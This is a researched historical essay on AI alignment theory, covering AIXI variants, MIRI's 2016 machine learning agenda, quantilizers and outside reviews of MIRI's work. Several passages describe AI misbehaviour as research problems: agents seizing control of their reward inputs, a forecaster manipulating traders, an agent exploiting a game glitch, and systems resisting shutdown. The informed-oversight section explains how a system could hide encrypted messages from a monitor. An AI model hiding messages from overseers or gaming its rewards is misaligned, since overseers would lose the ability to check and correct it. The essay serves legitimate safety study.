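People who worked on AIXI had seen the problem before Bensinger wrote about it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the wall between agent and environment in two steps. They began by storing the agent's code and memory in the environment. At each step the agent proposes the next version of itself, and the environment determines what it actually becomes. The agent could then predict, for example, that people will give it new sensors or better code. But an imaginary outside computer still does its thinking, so they went on to make the environment run the agent as well. The definition of the best agent becomes very short:

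$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π<sub>1</sub> is the agent's initial program, which can have at most *l* bits, and π<sub>*t*</sub> is what that program has become by step *t*. The function ρ gives the probabilities of what the environment does, *u* is utility and γ<sub>*t*</sub> is the importance of step *t*. The formula contains no actions. The only choice is the programmers' choice of the initial program, and the laws of the environment govern everything after that.

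Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern they call its "heart", and utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. If the square is large enough, it may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge these patterns.

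The equation describes what a programmer who wants to build an AI is choosing. It gives little help with the choice because it requires a good model of the universe, which Orseau and Ring admit they lack. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter later judged that the framework makes too few assumptions to be a convincing theory of intelligence.

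MIRI took an interest in this work early. The institute's 2009 Singularity Summit included a talk on AIXI, which The New Atlantis covered sceptically. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Muehlhauser asked Orseau about his proof with Ring that some advanced agents would seize control of their own inputs to maximise reward, like rats able to stimulate their own brains. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) took up Orseau and Ring's framework and appeared in conference proceedings that Orseau co-edited. Three AIXI researchers commented on a draft of Bensinger's dialogue, and one called it far more thoughtful than the average criticism of AIXI.

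MIRI's reflective oracles offered another fix by letting AIXI's hypotheses include agents like itself. A simpler idea is to have AIXI predict its own actions in the same way as its observations. Many people assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found that nobody had analysed it in detail. They considered a world in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never learns this rule. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to one fixes the problem in worlds without chance. It is unclear how much the failure matters, since the agent might never choose those sequences.

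### How a bad prior can ruin AIXI

The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program does. This hardly matters for prediction, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such bound holds for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter start with any behaviour that a computer could follow, such as sitting still, and choose a language that gives a large weight to one peculiar world. This world looks normal as long as the agent sits still, but if the agent ever does anything else, it gets zero reward forever. While AIXI sits still, nothing it observes counts against this hypothesis. Suppose total reward runs from 0 to 1 and the peculiar world has a probability of about 99%. Moving is then worth less than 0.01, so AIXI will sit still as long as it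 expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes another bad prior that stops AIXI*tl* from acting at all.

The result also affects the claims that AIXI is optimal, because AIXI gets the top score for intelligence only if the test uses the same language as AIXI does. With a badly chosen language, its score can be close to the minimum. Hutter had proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every agent, because some environment always rewards the agent's behaviour and punishes any departure from it. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

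One could try to rule out the contrived languages used in these proofs, but nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore had designed an agent that explores enough to approach the best possible reward on average, whatever the language, but it has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where nothing it does makes much difference, since it is then doing as well as it still can. Leike went on to work with MIRI's Taylor and Fallenstein on the grain of truth problem.

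### Limited machines, readable programs and causal diagrams

AIXI has unlimited time to think. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had already described an alternative in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They asked which program does best on a given machine when the time it spends thinking is taken into account. If a chess clock allows one minute, a program that finds a decent move in ten seconds is better than one that finds the perfect move in an hour. Formally, the best program is the one with the highest average utility in the environments it is likely to meet, out of all the programs that fit the machine.

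Russell and Subramanian constructed provably optimal programs for simple kinds of design, and suggested that AI as a whole could be the study of bounded optimality. Their definition of bounded optimality suits real computers much better than AIXI does. But the agent is still separate from its environment, as Orseau and Ring pointed out, and someone has to specify the machine and the environments beforehand.

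Program equilibrium deals with agents that can read each other's code. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in 2004. His best-known example is CliqueBot, but he also proved more generally that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself.

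Such outcomes can be quite unfair. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, both players might get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. One player's program could always cooperate while the other's cooperates 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. The first player can't do better by submitting a different program, because the second player's program would then always defect, leaving the first player with at most 1. The theorem therefore doesn't predict which outcome the players will reach. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that Tennenholtz's programs are also very brittle. MIRI's FairBot was one attempt to overcome this.

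Tom Everitt, who had worked with Leike and Hutter on decision theory, took another approach with colleagues in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019). They draw arrows from causes to effects in a diagram that marks the system's decision and its utility. Suppose a program forecasts share prices and is rewarded for accuracy. If traders read the forecast, arrows lead from the forecast to the traders, then to the price, and then to the reward. The program may then have an incentive to influence the traders so that its forecast comes true. Rewarding it only for forecasts that nobody reads removes this path.

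A later paper, *Agent Incentives* (2021), gives exact rules for identifying four kinds of incentive from a diagram, including what a system has reason to control as a means to its goal. Researchers have used the method to study interruption and tampering with rewards. The method requires no numbers, but it therefore doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Researchers also have to know the causal structure, which is easier when they designed the system's objective themselves. The method is the easiest of these theories to use, partly because it doesn't try to explain how an agent thinks.

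### Universal AI research in 2025 and 2026

Research on AIXI and its variants, known as universal AI, is active again. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent that predicts how much reward each action will bring without modelling the environment. They prove that it eventually comes arbitrarily close to optimal if its hypotheses include the truth. Damini Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* returns to the problem of learning a rule that covers only part of the data, such as "every second digit repeats the one before". Solomonoff's original predictor can fail at this, but Kusum shows that the version with a reflective oracle succeeds, even if the rule gives only a range of probabilities.

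Kim and Kusum have fellowships connected with AIXI Labs, a London nonprofit that Cole Wyeth founded, with Hutter as research director. In its 2026 announcement, AIXI Labs said it would study risks and safety measures in variants of AIXI and then test them on agents built from language models. It compared its longer-term aims to MIRI's earlier research mission, but it planned to publish openly. This was largely because it thought superintelligence would probably arrive too soon for its work to speed up AI progress. Wyeth was moving away from "curiosity-driven agent foundations" toward more direct safety work, partly because he had made bad predictions based on his view of the limits of language models.

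Genewein and colleagues see AIXI as connected to the systems companies build through prediction, since training a large model to predict internet text can count as a rough, limited form of Solomonoff's method. They are less sure that AIXI is a good model of how these systems make decisions, because it is unknown how far today's models learn to plan as AIXI does. They also say that universal AI theory has not been the main force behind modern AI.

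A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement went further, arguing that AIXI aims to maximise reward, whereas developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want and choose training methods that make the signal work. A proof about AIXI might therefore be of little use for understanding a system trained this way. AIXI Labs believes that agents trained to pursue long-term rewards will become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but concedes that it has not yet made this claim rigorous.

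## The machine learning agenda of 2016 and why it faded

Soares and Fallenstein wrote the 2014 agenda without assuming what kind of program AGI would be or when it would arrive. By 2016 neural networks had learned to play Atari games and had helped a program beat the world champion at Go. In May, MIRI (2016) announced a second research programme, on what to do if methods much like those already in use turned out to be enough for AGI. Jessica Taylor led it. She, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch made up half of MIRI's team, and they planned to spend most of their time on the programme for at least a year. Fourteen months later, Taylor and LaVictoire had left MIRI and the programme had produced few results.

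### How the assumptions changed

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) described eight problems for the new programme. Most belong to the parts of the 2014 agenda about tolerating designers' mistakes and specifying good goals. The list leaves out most of highly reliable agent design, including decision theory and logical uncertainty. MIRI expected the new work to help most if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and developed fairly directly from existing machine learning. In an online discussion of *MIRI update and fundraising case*, one participant called this a relatively pessimistic scenario, because there would be little time for alignment research and the technology would be poorly understood.

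In October 2016 MIRI (2016) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. One person asked why an institute that looked for neglected research was moving into machine learning. Taylor answered that the possibility of AGI coming soon deserved more attention because people would have done less safety research by then. She also thought machine learning systems were easier to think about because they were concrete. Soares did not see the new programme as a change of strategy. He said MIRI had hired people with their own views of the problem, and they were pursuing those views.

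The researchers hoped to learn how to build an AI that carries out limited tasks rather than one that tries to improve the whole world. A solution still had to work for systems far more capable than any that existed, so it could not depend on the system failing to think of something. Greater ability can make the problem worse. For example, a program rewarded for points in a video game may play normally while it is weak, then find a glitch that gives it enormous scores and stop playing the game.

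That summer a group including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, published a similar list of problems. Their list focused on experiments with existing systems, while Taylor and colleagues chose broader questions that fewer people had studied.

### The eight problems

1. **Inductive ambiguity identification:** How can a system notice that its training data do not settle a case, and ask a person about it?
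2. **Robust human imitation:** How can a system reliably copy what a trusted person would do in a difficult task?
3. **Informed oversight:** How can a system act in ways that its overseer is able to judge accurately?
4. **Generalizable environmental goals:** How can a system aim to put a sandwich in a room, and not just to make its camera show one?
5. **Conservative concepts:** How can a system that has studied 100 burritos make more normal ones, and not tiny ones that barely count as burritos?
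6. **Impact measures:** How can a system build a house without large side effects, such as tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials?
7. **Mild optimization:** How can a system stop once it has achieved its goal well enough?
8. **Averting instrumental incentives:** How can designers remove a system's reasons to deceive its operators, gather resources or resist being switched off?

### Mild optimization and quantilizers

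Bostrom had suggested building an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that such an AI might still choose an extreme plan. If its task is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and the AI would accept this plan because it is good enough.

Taylor described her alternative, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015. A quantilizer starts with a distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%, as measured by γ.

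Suppose a trading program has 100,000 possible plans, and a human trader would be equally likely to choose any of them. Expected profits are spread evenly from zero to $100,000. The most profitable plan also crashes the market and does $100 million of damage, which the program's utility function ignores.

| Method | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Average damage | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
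| Imitating the trader | $50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | $49,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | $95,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $85,000 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | $99,500 | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | −$500 |
| Maximiser | $100,000 | Certain | $100 million | About −$99.9 million |

The 0.1-quantilizer does best here because it gets most of the available profit and rarely picks the disastrous plan. More generally, a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction *q* makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under γ. For any hidden cost *c* that is never negative, this gives a limit on the expected cost:

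$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\gamma}[c]$$

So the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of following γ, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that this is the best one can do. *When to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing gets the most expected utility if no action may be more than a certain number of times as likely as it is under γ.

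The limit is useful only if γ is safe and good plans are not too rare. Suppose only one in a million of the plans a person might propose would cure a disease. Even if a 0.01-quantilizer ranks the plans perfectly, only one in 10,000 of its choices will work. Success would be likely only if *q* were about one in a million, and the expected harm could then be a million times higher than under γ. Taylor and colleagues saw the choice of γ as the main difficulty. Taylor had also found that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games.

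Another objection is that an agent can be dangerous without maximising anything. An agent designed to make only a few trillion paperclips might still get rid of people in case they switch it off. A quantilizer would be very unlikely to do this if such plans were rare enough under γ, so answering this objection also depends on finding a suitable γ.

### Informed oversight

One way to train an AI is to have a person rate its actions and reward it for high ratings. Taylor and colleagues argued that this may be unsafe even if the person is more intelligent than the AI, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. They credited Paul Christiano with much of the thinking on this problem.

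The main example is a program that writes novels. The program might be much less intelligent than its overseer but still able to copy an old novel and reword it. The overseer would easily recognise the copying with both books side by side, but does not know which book to look for. If the overseer rates the copied novel highly, training rewards the program for plagiarism.

In a more extreme example, one system draws pictures of cats and a second checks that the pictures contain no secret messages. The first system could encrypt a message to a third party and hide it in tiny variations of colour that ought to be random. Without the key, the second system can't tell the message from random noise, however intelligent it is.

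Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report along with each action. The novel-writing program would list the books it had drawn on. If the program were rewarded only for the novel's rating, it could get a higher reward by leaving out a book it had copied. Training would therefore also have to reward informative reports, even when they lower the novel's rating.

It is unclear what the reports should contain. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and the system might misbehave in some third, unforeseen way. Overseers could also examine the system's internal workings. Researchers already had some methods for this, but Taylor and colleagues thought those methods did not yet deal with a system that could manipulate its overseers.

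### Why MIRI put the agenda aside

In August 2016, MIRI expected modest progress from Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey (MIRI 2016). The grantmaker Open Philanthropy hoped the new direction might improve MIRI's research. But Taylor spent much of the next year on other work, including the logical induction paper and trying to understand why Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed. Soares said in October that MIRI had probably spent too much time writing up results and proposals, including the agenda.

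The most concrete work that followed was on ambiguity. One existing method, "knows what it knows" learning, keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and gives an answer only when they all agree. If one hypothesis is that the user cares about the type of tank in a picture and another is that they care about brightness, the system asks for help when the two give different answers. Efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses had to be right. Taylor, with Carey's help, posted some ideas about the problem on a research forum, but by mid-2017 she thought they were probably a dead end.

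MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* rated progress in 2016 on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Most research on the machine learning agenda fell under error tolerance, which got 1, or value specification, which got 2. MIRI had predicted 3 for both. Logical uncertainty and the study of agents inside their environments together got 5. For 2017, Soares expected only 1 in both error tolerance and value specification.

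MIRI reported in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and that four full-time researchers, including Abram Demski, had joined. In its *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI said it had reduced work on the agenda because the problems had proved "less obviously tractable" than those in its other agendas. It still considered the problems highly important and said it returned to them regularly. It also said that the agenda's researchers had moved on to other projects on good terms.

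Taylor gave a fuller explanation in a personal statement, which Bensinger (2017) listed among MIRI's research news in the *June 2017 Newsletter*. She thought progress was slow mainly because the problems were very hard. The researchers had chosen them because they seemed important and might be solvable, whereas with logical uncertainty, researchers had a strong intuition that a solution existed. The new agenda also took on nearly the whole alignment problem at once, including goal specification, which the agent foundations work had partly avoided.

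Taylor preferred theory to experiments, and she found that these problems did not suit pure theory. A mathematician working on logical uncertainty could recognise a good answer, but it wasn't clear that the problem of environmental goals could be stated mathematically at all. She came to believe that people were confused about some basic concepts, and that formalising their existing ideas would fail.

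The work had stalled before the programme's leader left, so the departure alone does not explain why it ended. By spring 2017 Taylor was already studying a different problem with Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat: how methods like Solomonoff induction might give rise to misaligned agents. MIRI still seemed to believe the programme's assumptions. In 2017 its staff thought AGI before 2035 was somewhat more likely than they had a year or two earlier, and they gave more weight to AGI that resembled existing machine learning, which should have made the agenda more relevant. MIRI was also starting new, partly private projects that involved more programming. These may have drawn attention away from the agenda, but MIRI did not give this as a reason.

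### Later work on the eight problems

In December, MIRI (2017) placed most of the agenda under "robust delegation", the problem of handing a task to an agent one can trust. MIRI later rated its 2017 progress in that area at 4, after predicting 1. That progress included Carey's work on shutdown and a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for learning what people want. But much of it was on topics outside the agenda, such as agents that approve their successors, so it was not a late success for the agenda as a whole.

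Other researchers took up several of the problems:

- **Averting instrumental incentives** is still an active subject, mostly in the form of the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is a recent example.
- **Environmental goals** overlap with the problem of systems that tamper with their own rewards, which researchers have studied with causal influence diagrams.
- **Mild optimization** has had a smaller following. By 2019 researchers had adapted quantilizers to learn from demonstrations. The system ranks examples of people doing a task by how well they score, and imitates only those near the top.

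It is hard to say how much of this work the agenda inspired. Mallah (2017) borrowed heavily from it, the 2014 agenda, and the list by Amodei and his colleagues for a map of AI safety research. But many of the ideas had come from Christiano, and the 2014 agenda already included the shutdown problem.

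## Outside reviews of the research, 2015 to 2019

MIRI was outside academia, and its research did not fit neatly into any academic field, so few people were in a good position to judge it. Open Philanthropy made the most thorough attempt in 2016. Karnofsky, who had criticised MIRI in 2012 and was now Open Philanthropy's executive director, reached the review's conclusions with two programme officers, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey.

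### How Open Philanthropy reviewed the work

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months, all on highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with systems that reason about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, and two of them read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student to help judge how much progress MIRI had made. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so it presented the result in person to Dewey and Christiano.

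Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. Staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

The advisors generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

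Reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive. After talking to the advisors, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000. It was unsure of its assessment, partly because Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It also wanted more people and more varied ideas in a small field, and it credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001. But it thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

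### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the detailed criticism. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the paper that impressed people. It concerns a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version should be able to check its own successor in the same way.

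Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL, a logic for computer-checked proofs. HOL cannot show that all its own proofs are reliable, so they used a series of stronger and stronger assumptions, each adding one more extremely large set. Anyone who assumes that *n* + 1 of these sets exist can trust proofs that assume only *n*. A program that starts with a large enough *n* can therefore approve as many generations of successors as its designers want.

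The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on an actual self-updating program. One advisor thought this was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than most safety research. The advisor expected AI systems to use logic when it was useful rather than reason mainly by proving theorems.

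Reviewers were less enthusiastic about *Inductive Coherence* (2016), which proposes a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and an algorithm that meets it. One professor pointed out that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. A quantity that grows like 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> has more than 300 digits when *n* is 10. The professor also suspected that nobody could tell how close an early estimate was to the final one.

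An advisor doubted that the standard had much to do with safety. A system that misses a pattern can still be safe if it knows how uncertain it is, and meeting the standard wouldn't stop a system from being certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more time. The advisor preferred research like the recent work on Q-learning, a popular way of training systems by trial and error. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and researchers had found a correction that improved real systems.

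The harshest comments were about *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), a paper on predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in MIRI's proof. This reviewer also asked why MIRI had not used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records.

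Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that the paper itself contains a case where the standard method fails. In that case, a fair coin determines a long run of identical outcomes, another coin determines an even longer run, and so on. After a run of heads, the forecaster who always predicts heads has the best record. The standard method then assigns heads a probability close to 1, although the next coin is just as likely to land tails. MIRI also published clarifications to the proof. But Soares agreed that the result was small and fairly easy to come up with.

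### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before the reviews, Beckstead had asked Soares to predict how people would respond. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers:

| Paper | Bad | Indifferent | Good | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Very positive |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Mostly indifferent |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Mostly negative |
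| *Optimal Predictors*, a draft by Vanessa Kosoy | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares accurately predicted some of the complaints, including the one about ignoring standard simplifications. MIRI had argued that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence against the research, but MIRI also had no obvious way to show outsiders that the research was good. However, the warmest review went to a paper that Soares had given only a 10% chance of a good reception, which suggests that outsiders could recognise merit in unfamiliar work.

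Yudkowsky argued in advance that progress in AI safety mostly meant greater conceptual clarity, and that difficult mathematics was the wrong thing to look for. Armstrong's first proposal for an agent that doesn't mind being switched off, for example, had failed but gave people a definite problem to work on. Yudkowsky expected the techniques that eventually mattered to have a simple core, which a reviewer would read in three paragraphs and think obvious. He thought a hard proof usually meant that MIRI was still "flailing around". MIRI later developed this defence under the name "deconfusion".

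Soares accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason, and that systems using probabilities might avoid the Löbian obstacle. But he thought aligning a system without that understanding would be much harder than the advisors believed, and he was more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He expected these two disagreements to explain most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisors'.

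The choice of papers also limited what Open Philanthropy could learn. It had asked MIRI to favour newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires might achieve. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped with. Soares had suggested the paper on the grain of truth problem, which he thought had a better than 40% chance of being well received by outside reviewers, but it was not among the final five.

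Soares had also wanted to count *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result, because he thought they were interesting mainly in combination. *Inductive Coherence* made probabilities respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* made probabilities follow patterns, such as the frequency of a digit in π. Simple methods for doing one interfered with the other. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which no outside reviewer had a chance to read.

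Most of the academics had also seen little of MIRI's work. One, who thought MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", had looked at only two or three of its other papers, and not carefully. This is less of a problem for the judgement about relevance, which came from the advisors and from Dewey's much longer study.

### Dewey's essay on highly reliable agent design

In 2017 Dewey set out his own reasons at length. He wrote that he had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp argument. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, therefore gave the best case he could find for the research, in four steps:

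1. **Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene once many plausible systems are capable enough.** Dewey agreed about the impact, and that there would be such a point for certain systems.
2. **Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide, designers will probably make many mistakes.** Dewey agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying accounts. He doubted that MIRI's research would produce one that described real systems.
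3. **Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.** Dewey accepted this only for some plausible mistakes.
4. **People should therefore start by developing a satisfying account.** Dewey agreed that they need some description of a system that gives them confidence in it, but thought other research was more likely to provide one.

Soares replied that he would change the third step. He worried about early design choices that seem small but later make a system extremely hard to align. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Soares did not expect most serious flaws in an AI to cause a catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system would not work, or that its developers would see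 that it was misaligned but be unable to fix it.

Dewey roughly estimated a 25% chance that the research would apply to early advanced AI. Because few AI researchers supported the work, he gave a mature version only a 20% chance of significantly helping them build aligned systems, even if people did little other alignment research. He was about 75% confident that other approaches were more promising, which reduced his estimate to about 10%. MIRI's researchers were much more optimistic, and he respected them enough to think it would be wrong to give their views as little as a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

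Dewey questioned whether the theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design it or fix its problems. One might in theory describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but this might not help anyone understand how the network could fail.

Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used, and that probability theory, his usual example, was a better comparison. Another commenter suggested temporal logic, which lets programmers state precisely how several processes should share data. It describes only part of a program but makes that part much easier to get right.

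Dewey considered whether so few AI researchers supported highly reliable agent design because they were ignoring good work from a group that wrote differently and stood outside academia. He thought philosophers had done this with MIRI's decision theory, since the few he knew of who had studied it seriously thought it was a significant advance. He wrote this before Schwarz and MacAskill published their objections to functional decision theory. He had no similar evidence about the rest of highly reliable agent design. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and other researchers had taken up MIRI's work on corrigibility and on specifying values.

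One commenter pointed out that all four advisors had a background in machine learning or favoured it as an approach to alignment, so they might share a blind spot. Another replied that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach and gradually moved toward machine learning.

As an alternative, Dewey favoured training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It would not need a perfect model of human judgement because, as Christiano had argued, it takes very little understanding of people to know that they do not want an AI to kill them. The system should also check with people whenever it was unsure.

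A commenter objected that Christiano's version of this approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. For instance, an AI might fall behind its competitors if people disapproved of certain dangerous techniques that the competitors used. Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because he was already writing code for them. He also thought that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems, since Solomonoff induction and logical inductors can be unreliable in much the same way as machine learning. This is fair, but it does not show that his approach could solve those problems.

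Dewey concluded that somebody should fund enough of this research to find out whether it was more useful than it looked. He thought MIRI was about the right size for that, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### Larger grants and a donor's view

Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support that October. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it was less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

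After considering the advisors' arguments, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, as in 2016, that the research was valuable, though it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that the increase depended on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere.

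In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant, which it increased that November to a total of $2,652,500. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* offered no new assessment of the research. Open Philanthropy saw the arguments for and against much as before, and a committee on support for effective altruism organisations set the amount. Open Philanthropy gave another $7,703,750 in 2020. The larger sums are therefore weak evidence that experts' opinion of agent foundations had improved, beyond the one favourable review of logical induction.

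A donor writing as Larks published a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations, beginning in 2016. Larks explained in *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* that the aim was to do something like what GiveWell does for health charities. Larks compared what each organisation had produced with what it had spent, and admitted that the final weighing was subjective. In the 2017 edition, Larks called MIRI's work a "long-shot bet" that its view of the strategic situation was right, and said MIRI was "basically irreplaceable" if it was. Open Philanthropy had similarly argued that most other funders were unlikely to support such unusual research.

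### The advisors' 20-year condition

The advisors' 20 years will end in 2036, and halfway through, their condition looks likely to be met. Deep learning has produced the most capable AI systems, and Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes exponential improvement that may be speeding up as AI helps to develop AI. If the condition is met and the advisors were right about its implications, most of the 2014 agenda will have been of little direct use.

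Soares, though, had expected that people would probably not understand the first such systems in a principled way, and thought that this would make them very hard to align. The evidence on that difficulty is mixed so far. According to Windows on Theory, more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow written specifications. This somewhat supports Dewey's hope that training could achieve a good deal without MIRI's kind of theory. But alignment has not improved fast enough to match the higher stakes, and developers still can't make models fully robust against people who try to make them misbehave.

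Open Philanthropy also thought in 2016 that safety research would probably work best in close contact with the most advanced machine learning. Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) argues that this contact had a downside, because alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable over the past decade. In a passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo adds that the field gave up some clarity about AGI to fit in with the concepts of machine learning. Both are reasons for some researchers to work at a distance from the leading companies, as MIRI did, but they do not show that MIRI chose the right problems.

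## Deconfusion as a research method

In 2016 Yudkowsky argued that progress in AI safety mostly meant greater conceptual clarity. Two years later MIRI explained its research in these terms. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, written with other MIRI staff, Nate Soares (2018) named the idea "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

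Soares recalled that in 1998, even serious thinkers discussing AI risk would say that the economy was already superintelligent, or that someone could just unplug a dangerous AI. But such an AI would have a reason to resist being unplugged. By 2018, Soares wrote, a 14-year-old could avoid these confusions by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". Logical induction involved no practical engineering, but MIRI was very excited about it and even checked that it wasn't dangerous before publishing it.

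### How it differs from similar work

Deconfusion often produces theorems, but people can prove a difficult theorem about a badly chosen concept and remain as confused as before. MIRI's new projects in 2018 also involved a good deal of programming, much of it in Haskell. Soares wanted these programs to test the researchers' intuitions, and said the programs would not be classifying images anytime soon. In the discussion of *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, Adam Shimi (2021) excluded proposed solutions to alignment from deconfusion because most of the work on them is problem solving.

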